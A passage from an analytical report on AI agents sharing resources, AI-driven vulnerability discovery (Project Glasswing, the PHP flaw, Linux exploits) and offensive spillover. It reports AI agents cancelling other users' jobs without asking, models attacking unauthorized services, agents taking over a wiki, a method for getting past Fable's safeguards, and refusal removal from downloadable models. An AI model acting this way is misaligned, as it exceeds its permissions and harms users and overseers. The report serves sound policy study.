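The programmers all worked for the same employer. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents working for different users who need the same resource. In 77 scenarios across four settings, they compared one agent that served everybody with a team with one agent per user. The table gives results for two Claude models. For the computing budget and the software queue, the figures are shares of the best achievable result. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

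| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged shared meals and trips. A single agent acting for all the users honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

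The causes varied. In the computing-budget scenario, many agents in large groups did nothing. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so behaviour that the affected users would strongly object to can raise a group's welfare score.

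Letting agents send each other messages did not always help. At the clinic, where agents could also leave notes on patients' records, Opus 5 teams did better with notes alone (81%) than with both notes and messages (70%). In the meal and trip setting, agents often completed an order before reading a message with someone's request.

A fix that worked in one setting could fail in another. Paliskara and colleagues improved the use of the computing budget by adding a team lead. But when only a lead could complete group orders, 47% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, about the same as the 46% that succeeded on a plain retry. When agents had to read their messages before completing the order, 73% succeeded. At the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. One agent serving everybody without those instructions succeeded 84% of the time.

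The comparison also favours the single agent because it receives every request directly. Real users may not want to share their plans with a common agent, and rival companies almost certainly won't. The gap therefore shows how much worse the group does with separate agents, but users could not always avoid that loss.

### Wording, copies and familiar games

The clinic and the pricing experiment both show how much a few sentences of instructions can change the result. A single score for how well a model cooperates therefore means little unless researchers also test other wordings. Users will write instructions that no researcher thought to test, and some will ask their agents to be ruthless.

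Most of these experiments also fill each group with copies of one model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirms that all five agents in a GovSim run use the same model. Copies tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when a task requires agents to choose differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. When all nine saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every job to the larger service and completed six. Agents in the other seven groups mostly chose the smaller service, and those groups completed two to four jobs.

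When each agent in a group saw a different number, nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs. The overall share of jobs sent to the larger service hardly changed, but agents within a group no longer all did the same thing. Real groups will often mix models from several companies, which might reduce this problem but could also bring together agents with incompatible habits, like the American and Indian drivers.

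Models may also recognise a game from their training data. Vallinder and Hughes warn that some games may be more common in one model's data than in another's, which would distort comparisons. Recognition may have affected results in GovSim, where models did better with fish than with sheep or factories, although all three versions use the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishing version is simpler because the agents have only one quantity to track. Another possible reason is that overfishing is a textbook example that appears in the models' training data.

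### Evidence from agents in use

The German petrol stations still provide the best measurement of collusion outside the laboratory, but they used older pricing algorithms. Companies have since begun to use generative AI to set prices. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as examples. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that the gap between prices and costs grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This faster growth could be a sign of collusion, but it could also mean that AI is good at finding customers who will pay more, or that fast-growing firms adopt it first.

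For other failures, Paliskara and colleagues point to incidents, such as one in spring 2026 in which a group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. Such incidents show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Estimating the rate would also require counting the cases in which agents shared a resource without trouble. Operators of shared computers could do this fairly easily, since their logs should show which agent cancelled whose job.

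### Do more capable models cooperate better?

In GovSim, the strongest models of 2024 kept the shared resource from collapsing most often, and the models that were best at working out a sustainable catch lasted longest. Capability helps when agents fail because they don't foresee the consequences of their actions. Newer models would probably do much better at the fishing task for that reason alone.

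The results for teams are less encouraging. On the sepsis task, the gap between one agent and a team was 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A larger gap doesn't prove that stronger models make worse teams, because the gap can also widen when the single agent gets safer. But with gaps this varied, a developer who has tested one copy of a new model can't predict how nine will behave.

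*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that miscoordination should become less of a problem as models improve, because better agents can communicate and predict one another. It warns that conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more skilled agent is better at pursuing its own client's interests. The pricing results loosely fit that warning. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 but still kept prices well above the competitive level.

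## What happened when AI searched real software for flaws

Researchers have thousands of records of AI finding flaws in everyday software. Most come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the first partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

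About 50 partners began by searching their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, and this is the only part of the work outsiders can follow in any detail.

### From a suspicion to a patch

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Claude wrote an exploit that forges the digital certificates that verify a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine.

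Claude first produces a candidate flaw, which may be a crash or only a hypothesis, and estimates how serious it is. One of six outside security firms (or occasionally Anthropic) then tries to reproduce the problem and rates its severity again. If the flaw is real, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a private report to the maintainers. If the maintainers agree, they write and release a patch, which users then have to install.

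By 22 May, Claude had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures for the serious ones:

| Stage | Who does it | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate and rate it high or critical | Claude | 6,202 |
| Check it | Security firms, sometimes Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirm that it is real | The same reviewers | 1,587 |
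| Confirm that it is high or critical | The same reviewers | 1,094 |
| Report a high or critical flaw | Security firms and Anthropic | 530 |
| Release a patch | Maintainers | 75 |
| Install the patch | Users | Unknown |

Some maintainers asked for Claude's findings without waiting for a review, and up to 175 of the 530 reports reached them that way, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws.

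Claude was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. Of the 1,752 candidates that reviewers checked, 165 were false alarms and 493 were real but less serious. Reviewers confirmed the other 62% as serious. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 candidates and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection may be too high because it assumes that the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones, and Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look worst.

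The delays also began before any maintainer was involved. Reviewers had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that nobody had yet reported.

### The backlog by November

Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard that covers flaws of every severity. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited the dashboard's totals from 2 November.

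| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | about 2,800 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 650 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 | about 100 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | about 550 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch tripled. Claude finds candidate flaws faster than people can report them, and people report flaws faster than maintainers patch them, so both backlogs are growing.

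In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches, one of which was that it was too early to expect more. The usual rules of coordinated disclosure give maintainers 90 days before the finder publishes the details, and most of that time remained. This was a fair point in May, but it explains much less by November. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those 1,596 flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 1,596 were probably false alarms or duplicates, since nobody had checked 1,129 of them before Anthropic sent them.

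Another reason was that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic uses Claude to look for these silent fixes but admits it probably misses some. The true number of patches is therefore probably higher than 629, but nobody knows by how much.

The third reason was that maintainers had too much work, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The growth of the backlog fits this explanation best. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

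### Companies and volunteers

Organisations that fix their own code have patched flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Business customers used Claude Security, another Anthropic product, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws those customers had found, so we can't compare their repair rate with the 12%.

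By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Most of them must be in the partners' own software, because Anthropic's open-source search had found fewer than 38,000 candidate flaws even by November.

Firefox is also open source, so publishing the code doesn't in itself make repairs slow. Mozilla pays engineers to fix Firefox, and they don't have to persuade an outside project that a flaw matters. A company that runs its own online service can also install a patch as soon as it is ready. The maintainers of a free library may have to fit repairs around another job, then wait for thousands of other developers to adopt the new version.

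In October, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, signed up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source code. On 5 November they received a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a maintainer's account on daniel.haxx.se, says they agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and acting on one report would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

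Of the reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified one that met the project's recently raised standard for a vulnerability. Many reports included a suggested patch. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the problems were still unresolved when the maintainer wrote the account.

Ignoring such reports would be risky, because the same scanner had already helped find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. If someone used curl to upload a file to a malicious server, the server could in principle run its own code on that person's computer. The attack needs so many conditions that the most likely result is a crash, but the maintainers still rated its severity high. They also say that nonsense reports from AI have almost disappeared since the spring, and that the flood of mostly accurate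 reports they now receive is a harder problem.

### Doubts about the figures

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of Anthropic's May update. He complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without showing them the details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

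Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since they would help attackers exploit flaws that nobody has fixed. For now, it publishes a *hash* of each finding in a public ledger. A hash is a string of characters calculated from the full description, and it would no longer match if anyone changed that description. When Anthropic later publishes the details, outsiders can therefore check that it hasn't rewritten them. But they can't judge how important a finding is from its hash.

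Schneier's doubt about the model is harder to answer with Glasswing's data, because Anthropic did not run other companies' models on the same code under the same conditions. Even the Firefox comparison used two different versions of the browser.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has examined the ledger several times. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* noted that the ledger omitted a FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had publicised at the launch. Ten findings had also passed the 90-day deadline without publication. Garrity estimated that reporting every candidate at the pace of the first two months would take about 2.4 years. Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw to its public list.

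VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure" because the ledger marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed. That comparison is too harsh because most of the candidates had never reached a maintainer who could fix them. The dashboard also shows a higher total of 629 patches. The two totals probably differ partly because Anthropic withholds most details from the ledger until a flaw's disclosure window closes.

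VulnCheck also noticed that Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates by November, up from two in September, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this label means Claude had found the same flaw twice. Anthropic marks a finding as withdrawn if someone else already knew about the flaw, and only 419 findings were withdrawn for all reasons combined.

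VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions the 94% "true positive" rate. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if a reviewer confirms that the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. The curl results show how misleading this can be, since a similar share of the findings were real bugs but very few were vulnerabilities. But the curl reports had no outside review, and Claude itself had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so they are a poor guide to the flaws that reviewers confirmed as serious.

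### The PHP emergency

The flaw that drew the most public attention involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. People had noticed the flaw two years before AI tools showed how dangerous it was.

In 2024, after an outside audit, a developer fixing another flaw noticed a problem with how PHP handled running out of memory. Each request to a website has a memory limit. If a request reached the limit at a specific moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as complete. In theory, an attacker could use this to take over the server, but nobody knew how.

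According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team then considered several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing many outside developers to change their extensions. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing badly, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

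On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began another audit as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. With help from AI, its researchers found a way to take over a server without a password, and they reported it on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day, and Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. The foundation immediately made the fix its top security priority.

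AI's main contribution was therefore to prove that an attack was possible, which ended the hesitation over a flaw that people already half understood.

The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October, but the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online on the afternoon of the 20th. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the foundation blamed the security company Chainguard for breaking the agreement to keep the flaws secret. A forum user also admitted breaking it by accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

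PHP released emergency patches for two related flaws on the 21st. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). Many administrators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

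*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may well have been true in August, but InfoQ reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out. The attempt also came before the leak, so at least one outsider may already have known about the problem.

The mass attacks that many people feared had not arrived by late October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote on 30 October that the flaws had threatened to take down large parts of the internet, but that people had largely averted a wave of website hacks. A few days later, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, used a headline that described an exploit that "ravages servers". Whittaker's account seems closer to the truth, since Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*,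 asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted to what some called "Black October".

On 19 November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the original fix was incomplete, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

### How long should maintainers get?

Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) had announced that the company would cut the 90-day window to 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. EconoTimes reports that the change will start in January 2027.

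The PHP case supports both sides of the argument over this change. Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day, so a secret flaw may not stay secret for long once many people have capable models, which is a good reason to hurry. But PHP took 71 days after the first report to release a fix, even with several people working on it full time. Under a strict 30-day limit, the details would have become public in September, before website owners had a fix to install. Exceptions for difficult repairs, which Anthropic's earlier policy allowed, would help.

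Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have asked people to report any flaw below high severity in public, where others can help assess and fix it. They keep reports of more serious flaws private. They accept that public reporting will give attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

### The attacks that didn't happen

The lack of widespread hacking after the PHP patches has at least two possible explanations. Administrators may have installed the patches or shut down their sites just in time, or the flaws may have been so hard to exploit on ordinary servers that few attacks would have succeeded anyway. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of hacked websites alone.

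VulnCheck counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and found that attackers had exploited only two. One was a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let outsiders read a site's database. VulnCheck treats the low number as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but it could also mean that maintainers fixed the other flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the project.

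A trial could help separate these explanations. Anthropic could list similar open-source projects, search a random half of them first, and compare how often attackers exploited flaws in each half. Because attackers exploit few flaws, the list would have to be very long. It would also be hard to justify leaving important projects until last.

Defenders can tell more easily how much loss they prevented when they stop an attack under way than when they patch a flaw before anyone tries to use it. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account.

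### More repairers and temporary shields

Some of the new money goes to the people who handle reports. The PHP Foundation (2026) used a grant from Alpha-Omega, a programme linked to the Linux Foundation, to improve PHP's security. It set up a team to sort reports and coordinate repairs, and took on two more developers for security work, in July and September.

Money can't remove all the human work. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a member of the team reads every report and tries to reproduce it before judging it. Between July and late October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps group reports with the same cause, but people still make the decisions and work on every patch.

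Whoever finds a flaw can save maintainers some work by sending a fix with the report. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, from the Patch the Planet programme, links many findings to proposed code changes. Maintainers still have to review these changes, and the AI Cyber Challenge showed that a patch can pass every test and still be wrong.

Another approach is to protect systems while they wait for a patch. On 24 November, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool for computers that run the Linux operating system. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool* (2026) describes how it works:

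1. An AI agent finds a flaw or reads about a new one, then reproduces the exploit.
2. It writes a *shield*, a small program that blocks the step the exploit depends on.
3. It tests whether the shield stops the exploit and lets the service keep running.
4. The operator can watch how the shield would affect normal use before approving it.
5. Each computer checks the shield's digital signature, then loads it without restarting.
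6. The shield is no longer needed once the real patch arrives.

For the photo viewer that crashed on long camera names, a shield might reject any photo whose camera name has more than 32 letters. A few users would be unable to open an unusual photo, but the viewer would be safe from that attack while its developers worked on a proper fix. This would shorten the delay before defenders are protected, which mattered more in the patch-race model than finding flaws faster.

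In a controlled experiment, a shield written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, blocked an exploit for a flaw called Java4Shell. The tool is too new to have much of a record in real use. Attackers who get hold of a shield might also work out which flaw it covers, as they can with a patch. Some flaws are much harder to shield than the one in the photo viewer. The PHP mistakes were in memory management and error handling, which almost every request uses, and researchers found several ways to attack them. A shield narrow enough to let normal visitors through might have missed some of those attacks.

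## Evidence that defensive research helps attackers and speeds the race

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside tried to limit *offensive spillover*, the help attackers get from research meant for defenders. They wanted researchers to build detectors rather than programs that break into systems automatically. They also reported the criticism that cyberdefence research would do good only if funders strongly discouraged work on new attacks.

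The most productive defensive systems have not followed this rule. Maintainers want proof that a reported flaw is real and dangerous. A working exploit is the most convincing proof, as it was for PHP's developers, but a system that can produce one can also be used to attack.

### Nearly a thousand exploits for Linux

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. AI agents looked for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a computer. Other agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw, turn it into an exploit and write a patch. Security researchers reviewed the results before reporting them to the maintainers.

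OpenAI's agents began with 2,308 suspected Linux flaws, triggered 1,724 of them and wrote 948 exploits that gave full control, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per exploit. An attacker with the same system would need only one of these exploits and could skip the patches and the review.

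The agents also discovered at least ten new techniques for exploiting Linux. A technique may still work on other flaws after one is patched, so this part of the work is close to what the 2022 criticism warned about. Kernel developers can use the techniques to make whole classes of attack harder, but that would take longer than fixing a single flaw.

The exploits had a defensive use. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in separate work on Firefox, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and showed that 30 known ones were worse than people had thought. Without exploits, Mozilla might have put off fixing those 30.

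### Spillover in real attacks

In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Google found the exploit early, which may have prevented a large attack.

By November, attackers had automated more of the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) describes one such system, which compared web software before and after each patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, and wrote and ran an exploit without human help. Two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully automatic attack system used on real targets.

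The attacker's server also held data stolen from victims, but it contained ordinary break-in tools as well, so the automatic exploits may not have obtained the data. The case does confirm that AI can learn from a patch while most users are still installing it, which is the risk the patch-race model describes.

Attackers may need only a few days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. Riley reports that defenders used language models to write working exploits for two flaws in print-management software within a day of their disclosure. Three days later, an attack that probably also relied on language models began to hit hundreds of organisations. If half of all systems install a patch within 100 days, as Lohn and Jackson estimated, and people install it at a steady rate, about 97% of systems are still unpatched after four days.

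Attackers have also adopted tools that anyone can download. Security companies test their clients' defences by attacking them, and some programmers have published frameworks that let AI agents do this testing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives advice on defending against attackers who use such frameworks. According to Riley, one attacker customised a framework called PentAGI and spent more than a month scanning organisations in Asia for flaws.

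In September, an operator used another framework, Cairn, to attack universities in East Asia. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports Amazon's finding that the operator gave the agents little more than a list of targets and a goal. The agents failed for most of a day, then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical-imaging program and used it to break in. Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks with Cairn.

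PentAGI is the clearer example of spillover, because its developers built it for security testing. Cairn's developer describes it as a general problem-solving engine, so attackers who use it may be benefiting from general research on AI agents. With either framework, agents that run without restraint leave many traces, which currently makes them easier to detect.

### Would attackers have got this help anyway?

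An attacker who uses AI benefits from a capable model, software that organises the model's work, and the patches and reports that reveal flaws. Defensive research may have contributed to each of these, but companies also improve their models for reasons unrelated to security. A model that gets better at writing and understanding code will probably also get better at exploiting it.

Researchers could separate these influences with a few comparisons:

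| Comparison | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| An older and a newer general model, in the same framework | General progress |
| A general model and its security-trained version, in the same framework | Training for security work |
| One model with and without a published framework | The framework |
| Attacks on similar flaws with and without a public patch | Information from the patch |

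One comparison by OpenAI combines the first two rows. With the same framework, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 of the Linux flaws and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948, according to Bot Mutiny. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of the general model GPT-6 Astra with extra security training, so the increase could come from general progress, the extra training or both. Running GPT-6 Astra in the same framework would show how much each contributed.

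The best evidence on training comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. About five-sixths of the improvement over the predecessor (48 of 57.5 points) therefore remained without the attack material.

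That suggests most of the improvement came from general progress, but the true share could be smaller. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as the old one and differs mainly in its later training. If the base had already learned about attacks, better general training might simply have helped the model use that knowledge.

The automatic patch-reading system supports the same conclusion. It could use several leading models and others that ran locally, so its operator probably didn't need a model reserved for defenders.

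But general progress can't account for what attackers learn from patches, each of which gives them a place to look. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and those classed as high-risk rose from 131 to 350, according to Google figures in The Hacker News. AI searches by defenders probably explain part of this increase. Attackers would keep learning from patches even if they never got hold of a defensive model.

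The timing of attacks could provide further evidence. If attacks by people using older models increase soon after somebody publishes a new framework, the framework is probably helping the attackers. If attacks increase mainly when new general models come out, stricter rules for security research would do little to prevent them.

### How defensive successes could speed up the race

Hendrycks and Woodside thought cyberdefence research would have few capabilities externalities, because most of it applies existing models rather than improving them. This may be true of the research itself, but its results can still influence how much people invest in the next model.

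When a company's model finds thousands of serious software flaws, customers, investors and governments see how capable it is, and rivals have a reason to catch up. Customers who want the best protection will pay for the strongest model, and governments may fear what a rival state could do with such a model. Developers therefore have less reason to slow down for safety tests, even though their products are meant for defence.

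Events in 2026 fit this account. After Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI had its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, by June, followed by GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November. *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber and its companion product as an extension of the strategy OpenAI had used for GPT and ChatGPT.

Defensive work can also add to capability more directly, when records of it are used to improve models. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it would use material from some defenders' sessions to improve its models from 29 November, even if those defenders had turned off the usual setting for this. Part of the purpose was to strengthen safeguards against misuse, but records of skilled people finding flaws could also make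 a model better at finding them.

None of this proves that defensive work sped up the race. OpenAI was already competing with Anthropic in programming, and it might have released the same models on the same dates if Project Glasswing had never existed. Internal plans from before April would be much better evidence than the order of the releases. Evidence that a company had brought forward a training run or moved researchers to security because of a rival's results would make the argument much stronger.

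### The reply that defenders need the best models first

Anthropic's main reply is that attackers will get these abilities whatever it does. In June, it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. On this view, giving defenders the strongest model early lets them repair important software before then.

Suppose that, without any defensive programme, attackers and defenders would get such a model in 18 months. With the programme, defenders get it now, but the publicity speeds up competitors and attackers get it in 12 months. Defenders gain a year's head start, but attackers get the model six months earlier than they otherwise would. If cyberattacks were the only concern, the programme would probably be worth it, provided defenders could repair a lot in a year.

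The six months matter more for other dangers. If researchers need that time to learn to control highly capable models, better-patched software may not make up for losing it. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the largest danger can therefore accept the whole case for helping defenders first and still oppose the programme.

The argument for giving defenders a head start also gives the leading company a reason to keep racing, because it can offer that head start only while it is ahead. Two companies could each use this argument to justify racing the other. The argument works better for a company deciding who should first use a model it already has than for one deciding whether to build a stronger model.

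### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to vetted defenders. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

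Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that this affected even the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency that was using Mythos.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic first described the method as essentially asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But at least eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

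On 26 June, the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after a 19-day absence. By then, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The company also promised government testers more access to new models before release and set aside computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

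If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used other models for the same work. Defenders lost access to a model that was supposed to give them a head start. The order also gave other countries a good reason to build their own models, since it showed that the US government could cut off an American model within hours. It may have done more to encourage the race than to prevent attacks.

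### Restricted release and verified access

Both companies now restrict their most capable security models. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber its highest danger rating, "Critical", and at first released it only to selected customers of the Daybreak Red programme. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the limit to fears that the model could greatly increase cyberattacks if malicious users gained access to it.

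Restricting access to a model delays attackers only until they can get an equally good one elsewhere. Anthropic's Mythos Preview exploited about 17% of the flaws in ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI released four months later, scored 32.1%, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. The test conditions may have differed, but Anthropic's lead over its closest rival probably lasted only a few months. Defenders' lead over attackers may have lasted longer, because OpenAI restricted access to its models too.

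Verified access also leaves out most of the people who need protection. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the first 200 or so Glasswing partners would be one in a thousand. But adding users increases the chance that one of them will misuse the model or lose a password to someone who will.

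Checking users doesn't prevent a model from attacking the wrong target on its own, as OpenAI's models did earlier in 2026. In tests without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking unauthorized services 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to The Hacker News. The failure rate fell from about one in 18 to one in 1,400, but a customer who ran thousands of tests could still encounter a failure.

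Companies can also release a model to everyone and block dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with Fable. But most people who ask about software flaws want to fix them. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 such requests come from attackers, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 5% of the rest. It stops 99 requests from attackers and 4,995 harmless ones. Anthropic chose to block many harmless requests and acknowledged that the new classifier interfered more often with ordinary programming.

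### Delayed disclosure and attack data

Coordinated disclosure helps only until the patch is public. Because AI can now work out exploits from patches, a longer period of secrecy before the patch won't help people who take months to update. Secrecy could also have protected at most two-thirds of the Linux kernel flaws that OpenAI says its model found, because people were already discussing a third of them in public, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

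Of these measures, only removing attack material from the training data lasts once people can download the model. They can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers increasingly use models altered in this way. It is harder to teach a model the material that was left out of its training.

Moonshot's result shows that the protection is limited. The model's failure rate on the hacking test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Repeated attempts would help less if the model kept failing on the same difficult flaws, as it may in practice.

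An attacker could also retrain the model on the missing material, much of which is probably public. The value of removing it depends on how much money and skill retraining takes, which researchers could measure by giving a small team a fixed budget to bring the score back to 90.5%. Removing the material also hurts defenders, because a model that is worse at writing exploits is worse at proving that a flaw needs fixing. Volunteers who can't get access to a restricted model would be most affected.

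## What the UK's systemic AI safety grants paid for

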